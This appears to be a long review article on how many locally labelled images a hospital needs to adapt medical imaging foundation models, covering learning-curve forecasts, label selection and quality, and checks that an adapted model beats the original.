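The first row is the best result for a hospital with few labels. Interstitial lung abnormalities are subtle changes in lung tissue that can be an early stage of chronic lung disease, and recognizing them takes specialist training. But TANGERINE had an advantage because its pretraining included scans of other people from the same London screening programme. The comparison also left out Google's model, because data-sharing rules kept the scans off Google's servers. McConnell and colleagues used a separate validation set to decide when to stop training. At full size, this set would add about 92 labelled scans to the 46 used for training.

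Lung cancer needed more labels. When TANGERINE was trained on 40% of the labelled scans, its accuracy for cancers diagnosed within a year did not differ significantly from that of a dedicated cancer model trained on all of them. About 3,000 of the 3,741 scans went into the test set, so 40% of the training set was fewer than 300 scans, including about 62 of the 156 with cancer. Only about 2% of people in screening programmes have lung cancer, so a hospital would need about 3,100 participants to find 62 cases.

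McConnell and colleagues also trained small classifiers on TANGERINE's fixed embeddings. The classifiers were competitive on many tasks, but fine-tuning the whole model did better, especially for cancer. This may be because a small tumour has little effect on an embedding that summarizes the entire chest.

### Improving on the unadapted model

Improving on the starting model is an easier target and can take very few labels. In *Improving the generalizability of white blood cell classification with few-shot domain adaptation*, Chossegros, Delhommeau and colleagues (2024) trained a conventional network on images from Barcelona and Munich to sort blood cells into six types. They then adapted it to eight other collections, using 100 labelled images from each of the four largest, 20 to 25 from each of three smaller ones, and none from the last, where the network already did well. Average accuracy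 rose from 59% to 89%.

Retraining only the network's final classifier gave 71%, so changing the rest of the network helped a great deal even with 100 images or fewer. The opposite happened with tuberculosis. A likely reason is that this network could already classify the six cell types and mainly had to adjust to new cameras and magnifications, whereas the tuberculosis classifier had to learn a new diagnosis from embeddings that already suited chest radiographs.

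*Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* describes SonoBase, which outlines a structure after a user marks it with a point or a box. Its developers assembled 456,963 images with 1.6 million expert outlines from 53 collections and kept seven collections out of pretraining.

One of the seven came from health units in Sierra Leone and Tanzania, where operators with an hour's training used handheld probes. The task was to measure the circumference of a fetus's abdomen. With a box around the abdomen, the average error fell from 18.9 mm before adaptation to 17.2 mm with five labelled examples and 13.7 mm with 30, so the model was still improving beyond five. The best of three competition entries, trained on most of the 300 public examinations in the collection, reached 10.8 mm.

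A much simpler correction did almost as well as 30 examples. SonoBase's outlines lay about 3.5% inside the experts' outlines, so its measurements were systematically too small. The researchers corrected them with a straight line:

corrected circumference = a + b × measured circumference

Fitting a line reduced the error to 13.9 mm without changing the model. The line has only two values to estimate, a and b, so a few labelled cases might be enough, although the researchers used nearly all 270 examinations in the test.

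Adapting a model with five examples can also make it less accurate. MedSAM2, a model for outlining structures in many kinds of medical image, had an error of 14.8 mm before adaptation, lower than SonoBase's, but 29.8 mm after the same adaptation with five examples.

### When extra labels stop helping

*MedFMC*, the benchmark that counts each patient as one shot, shows how quickly accuracy rises with more patients on different tasks. Wang and colleagues adapted a network pretrained on everyday photographs using one, five and ten patients per class, and averaged the results over ten random draws. They also trained linear probes on about 20% of all patients. The table gives the AUROC for the same type of network.

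| Task | 1 patient per class | 5 per class | 10 per class | About 20% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal tissue on colon slides | 0.847 | 0.961 | 0.971 | 0.982 (79 patients) |
| Five grades of diabetic retinopathy | 0.645 | 0.727 | 0.752 | 0.948 (278 patients) |
| Jaundice in newborns | 0.559 | 0.686 | 0.727 | 0.794 (149 patients) |
| Four bowel lesions on endoscopy | 0.622 | 0.675 | 0.714 | 0.794 (16 patients, about 770 images) |
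| 19 findings on chest radiographs | 0.565 | 0.648 | 0.667 | 0.785 (970 patients) |

The colon slides needed few patients, and going from five per class to ten raised the AUROC by only 0.010. For the retinal photographs, the same step added only 0.025, but the AUROC reached 0.948 with 278 patients. A small gain from five to ten per class therefore doesn't show that more labels would hardly help. The method changed between the ten-per-class and 278-patient columns, but that doesn't explain the increase, because a linear probe trained on ten patients per class scored only 0.757.

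A small gain from doubling a very small training set is weak evidence that accuracy has reached its limit. BiomedAP's average accuracy was still rising at 16 labelled images per class.

For head and neck cancer, accuracy levelled off sooner. Nicke, Michelsen and colleagues (2026), in *Sample‐Efficient Transfer Learning for Histopathological Detection of HNSCC*, cut microscope slides from 112 patients into small patches and classified each as cancerous or not. They used fixed embeddings from Tissue Concepts, a medical foundation model whose training data did not include this cancer. With ten labelled patients, the average AUROC was above 0.90, and adding up to 40 more did not improve it much. The same network pretrained on everyday photographs reached only 0.87 with 50 patients.

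Labelling images from just ten patients still took a lot of work. The slides yielded 33,737 patches, or about 300 per patient, so ten patients' slides would yield about 3,000. To label them, someone had to outline the cancer on about 24 slides under a pathologist's supervision.

Nicke and colleagues also calculated the AUROC separately for each test patient before averaging. It therefore measures how well the model finds cancerous areas within one patient's slides, where the staining is likely to be similar. It doesn't measure how well the model decides which patients have cancer. When they tested on a mixture of patches from different patients, the results were lower:

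| Labelled patches per class | Tissue Concepts | Pretrained on everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 4,096 | 0.89 | 0.67 |

Tissue Concepts did about as well with 128 patches in total as with 8,192. The other starting model did worse with 8,192 patches than Tissue Concepts did with two.

Woerner and Baumgartner (2024), in *Navigating Data Scarcity using Foundation Models*, tested 16 pretrained models on 19 medical datasets with 1 to 30 labelled images per class, repeating each test on 100 random draws. With one image per class, the models' average AUROCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.68. With 30, the models came close to the accuracy of a model trained on the full dataset on some tasks but remained well short on others.

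The best starting model depended on the number of labels. Linear probes on BiomedCLIP, the only model trained exclusively on medical data, did best on average with up to five images per class. With seven or more, a much larger general model did slightly better. From about 20 images per class, fine-tuning ResNet-18, a small network pretrained on everyday photographs, did nearly as well as the best probe. So the choice of starting model tends to matter most when there are very few labels.

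Woerner and Baumgartner chose the training settings using separate labelled samples, which aren't included in the count of 1 to 30. A new hospital can avoid labelling extra samples for this by reusing the settings that worked for most models: the Adam optimizer, a step size of 0.0001, at least 120 training steps, and a classifier whose weights start at zero.

### The counts compared

The table brings together the main results.

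| Task | Starting model | Local labels | Result | Compared with | Specialists? | External test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis on chest radiographs | Chen and colleagues' chest model | 45 images | AUROC 0.95, non-inferior | Radiologists | Yes | Yes |
| Severe outcomes of COVID-19 | The same chest model | 528 images | AUROC 0.75 | A fine-tuned network | No | Not stated in the abstract |
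| Diabetic retinopathy, IDRiD | RETFound | About 140 images, plus validation | About equal | Networks with other pretraining | No | No |
| Diabetic retinopathy, MESSIDOR-2 | RETFound | About 430 images, plus validation | About equal | Networks with other pretraining | No | No |
| Interstitial lung abnormalities | TANGERINE | 46 scans, plus validation | Better | Other models trained on 460 scans | No | No |
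| Lung cancer within a year | TANGERINE | Under 300 scans, 62 with cancer, plus validation | No significant difference | A cancer model trained on all the labels | No | No |
| Abnormal tissue on colon slides | Network pretrained on photographs | 20 patients | AUROC 0.971 | 0.982 with 79 patients | No | No |
| 19 findings on chest radiographs | Network pretrained on photographs | Up to 190 images | AUROC 0.667 | 0.785 with 970 images | No | No |
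| Head and neck cancer on slides | Tissue Concepts | 10 patients, about 3,000 patches | AUROC above 0.90 | 0.87 with 50 patients and other pretraining | No | No |
| Six types of blood cell | Conventional network trained on two other collections | 0 to 100 images per collection | 89% accuracy | 59% before adaptation | No | No |
| Fetal abdominal circumference | SonoBase | 30 examples | Error of 13.7 mm | 18.9 mm before adaptation | No | No |

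Only the tuberculosis result compares the adapted model with specialists, and it is also the only one with a clear external test. The other rows can help a hospital estimate how much labelling it might save, but they give no evidence that the adapted models are as accurate as its doctors.

### Why the counts differ so much

#### The starting model

Results for tuberculosis show that the number of labelled images means little without context. In *MedFMC*, Wang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.583 with ten patients per class, whereas Chen and colleagues reached 0.95 with 45 radiographs. Wang and colleagues started from a network pretrained on everyday photographs and assigned each image to the class with the nearest average. Chen and colleagues' network had already learned from hundreds of thousands of chest radiographs.

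The tasks differed too. Many patients in *MedFMC* had other chest diseases, which are harder to tell from tuberculosis than clear lungs are. Radiologists labelled the *MedFMC* images, while Chen and colleagues had microbiology results. We therefore can't attribute the gap between 0.583 and 0.95 to pretraining alone.

Arizona State University's Ark+ was trained on more than 700,000 chest radiographs with expert labels, and its developers, too, expect good pretraining to reduce the number of labels needed. ASU News' *AI gives a helping hand to X-ray diagnoses* reports that Ark+ can identify rare diseases from only a few examples, but doesn't give a number.

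#### How visible the finding is

Abnormalities that affect much of the image are easier to learn from a few examples than small ones. With ten patients per class, Wang and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.811 for pulmonary oedema, which often clouds large areas of both lungs, and 0.706 for a raised diaphragm. For nodules, which can be only a few millimetres across, it was 0.513, barely better than chance. An embedding represents the whole radiograph, so a small nodule may change it less than the patient's build or position does. With few examples, the classifier can't separate the nodule's effect from these other differences.

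#### The number and frequency of the classes

A task with more classes needs more labels and allows more kinds of error, but the number of classes explains only part of the difference. The colon slides and the jaundice photographs both had two classes, yet with ten patients per class the AUROC was 0.971 for the slides and 0.727 for the photographs.

Rare classes can need many more labels than the overall accuracy suggests. In the largest collection that Chossegros and colleagues adapted to, only 441 of 103,466 cells were basophils, a type of white blood cell. After adaptation with 100 images, the network recognized 13% of them. Missing every basophil would have lowered its overall accuracy by at most about 0.4 percentage points. When the researchers varied the number of training images, overall accuracy hardly changed, but in one collection more images improved the results for rare cells.

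AUROC can hide the same problem. In *MedFMC*, the nine rarest chest findings had a higher average AUROC (0.639) than the ten most common (0.573), but a much lower average precision (0.056 compared with 0.205). Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over different thresholds, so it falls when a finding is rare. A hospital looking for a rare disease could therefore have enough labels for a reasonable AUROC and still get mostly false alarms.

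#### Whether the image contains the answer

Some outcomes depend on things the image doesn't show, and no number of labels can make up for that. Suppose 100 patients have extensive lung damage on a radiograph and 100 have mild damage. Half of the first group and a tenth of the second later become severely ill, and nothing else in the image helps predict who will.

The best possible model ranks everyone with extensive damage above everyone with mild damage. There are 60 patients who become severely ill and 140 who don't, which makes 8,400 pairs. The model ranks 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs correctly and 10 × 50 = 500 wrongly. The other 3,400 are ties, which count as half. Its AUROC is:

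(4,500 + 3,400 / 2) / 8,400 = 0.74

More labels could help a model reach 0.74 but not exceed it. Chen and colleagues' 0.75 for severe COVID-19 may be near a similar limit, or the model may have had too few labels. We can't tell which from a single result, but results at several training sizes would help.

The jaundice task has a similar limit. Wang and colleagues labelled the images from blood tests, using a threshold of 12.9 milligrams of bilirubin per decilitre, so two infants with levels of 12.8 and 13.0 get opposite labels even though their skin may look the same in a photograph.

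A model can also appear to predict an outcome by detecting something else. Zhou and colleagues checked whether their heart attack predictions depended on age, since older people have more heart attacks and their retinas look different. When the patients who had heart attacks were on average 5.3 years older than the others, a simple formula using only age had an AUROC of 0.63, higher than both networks pretrained on everyday photographs. RETFound performed about as well when the age gap was smaller, which suggests it had also learned something about the disease.

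## Estimating the number for a new hospital and choosing the images

Label counts from one study are a poor guide to another task, so a hospital has to estimate its own number. The usual method is to label a small pilot set, train the classifier on increasingly large subsets of it, plot accuracy against the number of labels, and extrapolate the curve to the target accuracy.

### The learning curve

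The curve usually has this form:

error(n) = c + a × n^(−b)

Here n is the number of labelled training images, c is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, a is the additional error at n = 1, and b sets how quickly that additional error shrinks as n grows. With b = 0.5, four times as many labels halve the additional error.

This formula, an inverse power law, has matched the results of many classifiers, but a particular task may not follow it. Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*, fitted it to classifiers of clinical text and waveforms. The error can also be 1 − AUROC, as in *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers*. The curve there for a set of protein measurements was 0.03 + 1.39 × n^(−0.716), which gives an AUROC of 0.90 at 65 samples.

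Suppose a hospital's curve has c = 0.04, a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives the number of labels for any target:

n = (a / (target error − c))^(1/b)

| Target AUROC | Target error | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 100 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 178 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 6,400 |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | Out of reach at any number |

Raising the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.90 takes 78 more labels, but going from 0.90 to 0.95 takes more than 6,000. The AUROC cannot exceed 0.96 because c is 0.04.

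### How uncertain a small pilot is

The hospital doesn't know a, b and c, and has to estimate them from the pilot. Suppose it measures AUROCs of 0.781, 0.834 and 0.871 with 20, 40 and 80 labels, which are the values of the curve above rounded to three decimals. Three points determine three unknowns exactly, so the fitted curve passes through all three points even if the estimates are wrong. The table shows what happens if the last measurement is off by only 0.01.

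| AUROC measured with 80 labels | Highest AUROC on the fitted curve | Labels for an AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.861 | 0.889 | Out of reach |
| 0.871 | 0.957 | 178 |
| 0.881 | 1.249, which is impossible | 109 |

Even the middle row is unreliable for higher targets. Rounding alone raises its estimate for an AUROC of 0.95 from 6,400 labels to about 11,300.

A real pilot is much less precise than this. If the hospital tests on 10 radiographs with an effusion and 10 without, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.87 is about 0.08. Using the same test images at every training size helps by making part of the error the same at each point, but the rest still distorts the curve.

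The result also depends on which images are in the training set, so the hospital should draw several random sets at each size and average the results. If the AUROC varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average of ten independent draws has a standard deviation of about 0.01. Draws from a pool of 80 images overlap, so the real improvement is smaller. At n = 80 there is only one possible set, so repeating the training doesn't show how the choice of images affects the result. Sizes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 would show the variation more accurately, but the hospital would have to extrapolate further.

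Figueroa and colleagues averaged 100 runs at each sample size and gave more weight to the larger sizes, which are closer to the sizes being forecast. They still needed between 80 and 560 labels, depending on the data and how they chose the samples, to forecast accuracy with an average error below one percentage point.

c is the hardest term to estimate because a small pilot lies far from the plateau. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a study of language models, fitted separate curves, each to 128 training runs. The curves agreed well near the data, but their estimates of c varied widely.

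### Tests of forecasts on medical images

Few studies have compared a forecast of accuracy on medical images with the observed result. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *How much data is needed*, trained a conventional network to recognize which of six body regions a CT image showed. They used 5 to 200 images per region, with ten repeats at each size, and assumed that accuracy would eventually reach 100%. The curve fitted to these results predicted 98% accuracy with 1,000 images per region, and they observed 97.25%.

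The error rate was 2.75% instead of 2%. On the fitted curve, 97.25% accuracy should have required only about 720 images per region. The task was also much easier than diagnosis, and the pilot had up to 1,200 images.

*Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification* (2026) fitted a power law to networks trained on subsets of heart ultrasound images. The forecasts for 10,000 images had little average bias and ranked the networks well. This is encouraging for large datasets but weak evidence about a pilot with 80 labels. Other studies report a forecast without testing it. For example, *Machine Learning for Diagnosis of Hematologic Diseases in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* estimated that 85% accuracy on spine scans would take more than 553 training samples.

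Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant test in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?* They trained linear classifiers on the fixed embeddings of three chest radiograph models and of ResNet-50, which was pretrained on everyday photographs. For each of 21 findings, they fitted the curve to results with up to 50 positive examples, averaged over ten draws. They then used it to forecast how many positive examples they would need to reach an AUROC of 0.90.

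The forecasts ranged from 8 positives to over a million. For pericardial effusion (fluid around the heart), the forecast was 79 positives with the XraySigLIP model, 5,486 with XrayCLIP, 98,922 with RadDINO and over a million with ResNet-50. A pilot can therefore help a hospital choose between starting models, even if the exact numbers are wrong.

Nechaev and colleagues conclude that 50 labelled cases are enough to forecast the final accuracy, but some of their own results count against this. With XraySigLIP, they forecast that 67 positives would give an AUROC of 0.90 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), but training on all the available data gave only 0.81. Atelectasis is common on chest radiographs, so the full set almost certainly had far more than 67 positives. They also required every curve to level off between 0.8 and 1.0, which biases the forecasts upward for findings that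 the model can barely detect.

Their "50 labelled cases" are 50 positives plus five negatives for each, or 300 images in total, so the hospital with 80 labels for adaptation could not run this pilot.

### Labelling in rounds

A small error in the predicted accuracy causes a large error in the estimated number of labels, because the curve is nearly flat near the target. If c in the worked example were 0.05 instead of 0.04, an AUROC of 0.90 would take 256 labels instead of 178, and no number of labels would reach 0.95. Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, found the same problem with everyday photographs. Their forecasts from 600,000 images were within 6% of the true accuracy, but their estimates of the number of images needed for the target, which was 900,000, were off by 120,000 to 310,000.

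Mahmood and colleagues recommend collecting labels in up to five rounds and refitting the curve after each. They also suggest fitting several types of curve, because some tend to underestimate the number of labels needed and others to overestimate it, so together they give a rough range. The example hospital could label another 50 radiographs and check whether accuracy rose as forecast before deciding on the next 50.

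Curves from similar tasks can also help estimate how many labelled images a hospital needs. *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms* (2026), which used gene-expression data, forecast the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes in full studies from pilots of 30 people. Fitting an ordinary curve gave an average error of 0.260, barely better than the 0.274 from assuming that more people would not help. Using what earlier tasks had shown about the curve's shape reduced the error to 0.180. A hospital that has already adapted a model to one chest finding could use the curve from that task as a starting point for the next finding.

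### The cost of finding positive cases

The forecast gives the number of labels, but for a rare disease most of the work is finding the positive cases. Finding 25 positives at 2% prevalence takes about 1,250 consecutive patients on average. Because the number found varies by chance, a hospital needs about 1,700 patients for a 95% chance of finding at least 25. Reading 1,250 radiographs at 30 seconds each takes more than ten hours. A pilot with 50 positives, like those in Nechaev and colleagues' study, would require about 2,500 patients before the hospital could fit the curve.

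An enriched sample reduces this work. The hospital searches old reports, diagnosis codes or the output of a rough first model for likely positives, and the radiologist reads only those. If half of them are truly positive, the radiologist needs to read 50 to find 25 positives.

Searching reports for positives finds only the cases that someone noticed, so the classifier may learn little about subtle ones. If positives come from the emergency department and negatives from outpatient clinics, it may learn to tell the departments apart, so the hospital should draw both from the same wards and scanners. If half the training images are positive, the classifier's probabilities will also be too high for ordinary patients. A random sample avoids these problems, but at 2% prevalence 80 images would contain only one or two positives.

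### Does active selection beat random choice?

In active selection, an algorithm chooses which images the radiologist should label. Many methods choose the images that the current classifier is least certain about. This requires a classifier that already works, and it can be counterproductive when there are very few labels. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) found that typical images help most when labels are few, and unusual images help most when labels are plentiful.

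Rustamov, Badawi and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Data Selection for Medical Image Classification via Graph Coverage*, found that accuracy depended heavily on which images were chosen. They trained networks on 2% of a set of bowel tissue slide images, about 1,800. Random choice gave a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, while choosing the images with the largest errors early in training gave 36.8%. Their own method, which picks images whose embeddings are close to many others, reached about 81%. However, it requires labels in advance because it takes an equal number of images from each class, so a hospital with an unlabelled archive could not use it in that form.

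Embeddings can also help a hospital choose which images to label first, before it has any labels. The hospital can group its archive into as many clusters as the number of images it can label, then label the image nearest the centre of each cluster. Gupte, Aklilu and colleagues (2024) tested this on everyday images in 100 classes in *Revisiting Active Learning in the Era of Vision Foundation Models*. With the first 100 labels, a linear classifier reached 72.4% accuracy, 24.4 points higher than with a random first set. After eight rounds of 100 labels, the lead had shrunk to 0.4 points.

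Much of that early lead probably came from covering more classes. A random set of 100 images misses about 37 of 100 equally common classes. With two classes of similar size, a random sample usually includes both within a few images, so a hospital looking for effusions should expect a smaller lead.

*MedCAL-Bench* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared random choice with seven other ways of choosing the first images to label, using seven medical datasets. RepDiv, the best method overall for classification, chooses images that resemble many others in the archive but differ from those already chosen. The table gives its accuracy at the smallest label counts, from a few dozen to about a hundred. The embeddings came from models in the SAM, CLIP and DINO families.

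| Task | Random | RepDiv with SAM | RepDiv with CLIP | RepDiv with DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 69.6% | 68.2% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Breast ultrasound | 73.7% | 78.2% | 62.2% | 80.8% |
| Pneumonia on radiographs | 85.6% | 88.8% | 89.6% | 89.1% |

RepDiv did better than random selection on pneumonia, slightly worse on skin lesions, and between 11.5 points worse and 7.1 points better on breast ultrasound. The breast test set has only 156 images, so a difference of several points in either direction could be due to chance. The skin results are weak evidence about selection, because about two-thirds of the lesions belong to one class and always guessing that class would score almost as well.

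In *nnActive*, Lüth, Traub and colleagues (2025) trained more than 7,500 networks to compare active methods for outlining structures in three-dimensional scans. All the methods beat plain random choice, which often selects empty background, but none reliably beat a random choice that made sure to include the structures of interest. A radiologist can include these structures by glancing at a scan before choosing which part to outline.

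Lüth and colleagues point out that comparing methods of choosing images means paying for a separate set of labels for each, so a hospital can't cheaply find out which method suits its own data. Clustering takes very little computation once the embeddings exist, so it is a reasonable way to choose the first training images. The pilot images for the learning curve should still be chosen at random, because otherwise the hospital can't tell how much of the accuracy came from the way they were chosen.

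### Label quality

Radiologists often disagree. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' study, two radiologists agreed on only 74% of images. Hospitals can reduce errors by having two people label each image independently (double reading) and a third settle any disagreements (adjudication).

Suppose a share q of the labels in two equally common classes is wrong at random. The difference between the two class averages shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q, and a simple classifier needs roughly this many times as many labels to make up for it:

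1 / (1 − 2q)²

With 10% wrong labels, the factor is about 1.6, and with 20% it is 2.8.

For training, reading more images once can be better than reading fewer images twice. If each reader mislabels 10% of images at random, two readers disagree on 18% of them. Reading 100 images twice, with a third reading to settle each disagreement, takes 218 readings and leaves about three wrong labels, which makes the set about as useful as 89 perfectly labelled images. Using the same 218 readings to label 218 different images once gives a set about as useful as 140 perfectly labelled images.

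A second reading is more useful when the disease is rare. A reader who wrongly flags 2% of healthy patients would add about 25 false positives to the 25 real cases among 1,250 patients. Rereading the 50 flagged images would remove most of the false positives with little extra work. Double reading also shows where readers follow different labelling conventions, a problem that more images can't correct.

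Wrong labels do more damage in the test set than in the training set. If a share q of the labels in a balanced test set is wrong at random, even a perfect model has a measured AUROC of 1 − q. With 4% wrong labels, that is 0.96, the same ceiling as in the worked example. A hospital whose curve levels off at that value should check its test labels before concluding that the images lack the information needed to do better.

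#### Labels from reports

If the archive includes radiology reports, software can extract labels from them. According to *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* (2025), this used to require training a custom language model for each task, but a large language model can now extract the labels from written instructions alone. A hospital could label thousands of radiographs this way. If 15% of 5,000 such labels were wrong at random, they would still be as useful as about 2,450 correct ones, far more than a radiologist could produce in a day.

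The errors are unlikely to be random, though, because reports omit some findings and phrases such as "no large effusion" are ambiguous. Testing against labels from the same reports would hide these errors. Nechaev and colleagues took both their training and test labels from reports, so their AUROCs partly measure agreement with the reports.

The example hospital could use report labels for training and its radiologist's hundred labels as a check. If the language model's label is wrong for 10 of those 100 images, its true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. The radiologist should look at each image before seeing the report, or the check will underestimate the error rate.

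### Fetal head circumference with a handheld probe

Gao, Hart and Sullivan (2026), in *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model*, tested how many local images it takes to adapt a model to new equipment. The model was a small network with 130,000 weights, not a foundation model. They trained it on about 800 hospital ultrasound images to outline the fetal head and calculated the circumference from the outline. They then applied it to images from a $1,350 handheld probe at a clinic in the US state of Georgia. The same sonographer also scanned each patient with hospital equipment on the same day, and that scan provided the reference measurement.

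The average error was 2.34 mm on hospital images and 16.12 mm on handheld images from 18 patients. Preparing the handheld images badly would have made this gap look much larger. They were tall, but the network took wide images as input, and squeezing them to fit raised the error to 49.45 mm.

One non-expert annotator traced the outline of the head on 28 handheld images. The researchers held out each of the 18 patients in turn and fine-tuned the network to reproduce the tracings on 2 to 27 of the other images. They made five random draws for each number of training images and trained for 600 steps each time. This part of the study used slightly simpler image preparation, so the error before fine-tuning was 17.06 mm.

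| Images for fine-tuning | Error against hospital record | Error against tracing | Errors above 40 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.06 mm | 9.49 mm | 5.6% |
| 2 | 18.38 mm | 11.79 mm | 10.0% |
| 4 | 17.94 mm | 10.59 mm | 7.8% |
| 8 | 16.93 mm | 9.53 mm | 6.7% |
| 16 | 15.69 mm | 9.53 mm | 4.4% |
| 27 | 16.00 mm | 8.67 mm | 3.3% |

Fine-tuning on two images made the model worse. Its error against the tracings rose by 2.31 mm, which was statistically significant, but the rise against the hospital record was not. The network was trained on the same two heads hundreds of times and probably lost some of what it had learned from the 800 hospital images. Gao and colleagues chose the step size using 27 images, so a smaller step size might have done less harm with two.

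From four images upward, the error against the record fell by about 0.78 mm each time the number of fine-tuning images doubled. This trend was significant, but the researchers decided to test for it after seeing the main results. It also compares fine-tuned models only with one another. No single number of images was significantly better than no fine-tuning. The largest improvement was 1.37 mm with 16 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 mm worse to 3.25 mm better. With 18 patients, the study could reliably detect only improvements of about 3 mm or more.

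Disagreement between the tracings and the hospital measurements, which averaged 10.44 mm, also limited the possible improvement. A model that reproduced the tracings perfectly would still have had an error of about that size. The error could therefore fall by only about 6.6 mm, and the best result achieved a fifth of that reduction. The true disagreement may be larger, because the annotator could see the hospital measurement while tracing.

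Gao and colleagues' conclusion that little correctable error remained explains only part of the result. Measured against the tracings themselves, the model's error started at 9.49 mm, and 27 images reduced it by only 0.82 mm. The small number of images is therefore at least as likely an explanation.

A simpler correction worked better for matching the sonographer's head measurements on the handheld images. The sonographer had made these measurements in ten patients, and the model's measurement was smaller every time. Adding a constant, estimated from the other patients, reduced the average difference from 8.12 mm to 3.49 mm. The same kind of correction increased the error against the hospital record from 15.74 mm to 17.43 mm, so before collecting any labels, a clinic has to decide which measurement the model should match.

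## Checking that the adapted model is better than the original

An adapted model can do better than the original on a hospital's labelled radiographs and still do worse on its future patients. Swapping the original for such a model is called a harmful replacement. To guard against this, the hospital needs to keep some labelled radiographs for testing, which leaves fewer for training.

### Dividing the labels

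The hospital uses labelled images to train the model, to choose between candidate models or settings (tuning), and to test how good the chosen model is. Many papers call the tuning images a "validation set". Images used for tuning can't also give a fair test, because the hospital has picked the candidate that happened to do well on them.

The hospital should divide patients, not images, between these uses. Two radiographs of the same person taken a day apart show the same ribs and the same pacemaker, and usually have the same diagnosis. If one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can get the second right by recognizing the patient. The same person can also appear in several datasets. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) used three datasets from one long-running Alzheimer's study and kept each person in only one of them.

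The five-group cross-validation described earlier gives the example hospital a test prediction for each of its 80 adaptation images, so it can use all 80 to compare the adapted model with the original. If the true AUROC is 0.80, the standard error is about 0.05 with these 80 images and 0.10 with the 20 it held back. Each version of the model learns from only 64 images, so the estimate may be slightly low.

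If the hospital also uses these predictions to choose between candidate models, the chosen model's score will be too high. Nested cross-validation avoids this by repeating the whole selection process within each training portion, without using the group held out for testing.

The 20 remaining images can serve as a locked test set. The hospital runs only its final choice of model on them, and only once. If the result is disappointing and the hospital tries another model, the 20 images have become tuning images. A test set this small can show that a model has failed badly, but not that it is slightly worse than the original.

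The hospital can score the original model on all of these images. If the original produces only embeddings, the hospital compares the adapted model with whatever it uses now.

### Why published results are often optimistic

Many studies of adaptation with few labels use equal numbers of labelled images per class and tune their settings on extra labelled images that they leave out of the count. A hospital can't rely on having balanced classes or extra labelled images.

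Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues removed both assumptions. They fixed every method's training settings in advance and tested three ways of drawing the labelled images: equal numbers per class, natural frequencies with at least one image per class, and natural frequencies with no minimum. The table gives balanced accuracy with an average of four labelled images per class, over nine tasks and 20 random draws.

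| Method | Equal numbers | Natural, at least one per class | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Linear probe | 59.0% | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| Tip-Adapter, fine-tuned | 63.1% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| SS-Text+ | 63.0% | 61.1% | 60.2% |

The fine-tuned version of Tip-Adapter was the best method when every class had the same number of labelled images, but it was no better than the unadapted model when classes appeared at their natural frequencies. A hospital that chose its method from the first column alone could have gained nothing from its labels. SS-Text+, which the researchers designed for this problem, combines each class's labelled images with a text description. It gives the images more weight as their number grows, and uses only the description for a class with no images.

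They also found that adding the tuning images to a linear probe's training set and keeping its settings fixed improved accuracy more than using those images to choose the settings. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu likewise used the same settings for every dataset.

### How often chance picks the wrong model

Suppose a test set has m diseased and n healthy patients, and the model's true AUROC is A. A standard approximation for the standard error is:

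SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Here Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). With six diseased patients, six healthy ones and a true AUROC of 0.80, the variance is 0.649 / 36 = 0.018, so the standard error is about 0.13. The measured AUROC could easily be 0.67 or 0.93, because there are only 36 pairs to rank and each one changes the result by 0.028.

Testing both models on the same patients removes some of this noise, because a difficult case tends to lower both scores. If r is the correlation between the two models' errors in measured AUROC, the standard error of the difference is:

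SE(difference) = SE × √(2(1 − r))

When both models are tested on the same 12 patients and their AUROC estimates have a correlation of r = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.13, compared with 0.19 if each model had its own 12 patients. Even with the smaller standard error, an adapted model whose true AUROC is 0.05 lower than the original's would score higher about 35% of the time.

Trying more candidates makes the problem worse. If five candidates all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and their errors have the same correlation of 0.5, the best of them will score about 0.91 on average, and the hospital will see a false improvement of 0.11.

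Xiong and colleagues studied how to choose between candidate models on a much larger scale. They trained conventional networks on one labelled dataset and adapted them to another without labels, using ten methods on brain MRI, chest radiographs and retinal scans, and saved more than 80,000 models. The best model for each of the 11 pairs of datasets had an average balanced accuracy of 84.5%. None of the 13 formulas for ranking models without labels was reliable across all the pairs. Even the best formula for each pair, which the researchers could identify only by using the labels, picked models with an average accuracy of 78.2%.

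They then used a few labels solely to choose a model. With five labelled brain scans, or 1% of the images in the other datasets, the chosen models averaged 74.8% accuracy. With 25 scans, or 5% of the images, they averaged 79.5%, five points below the best available models. In the largest dataset, even 1% was more than 260 images. The figures may be slightly too high, because the labelled images came from the same set they used to measure accuracy.

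A hospital with few labels is therefore better off testing two or three candidates it has good reason to think will work than searching through hundreds.

### MedAdaptAgent

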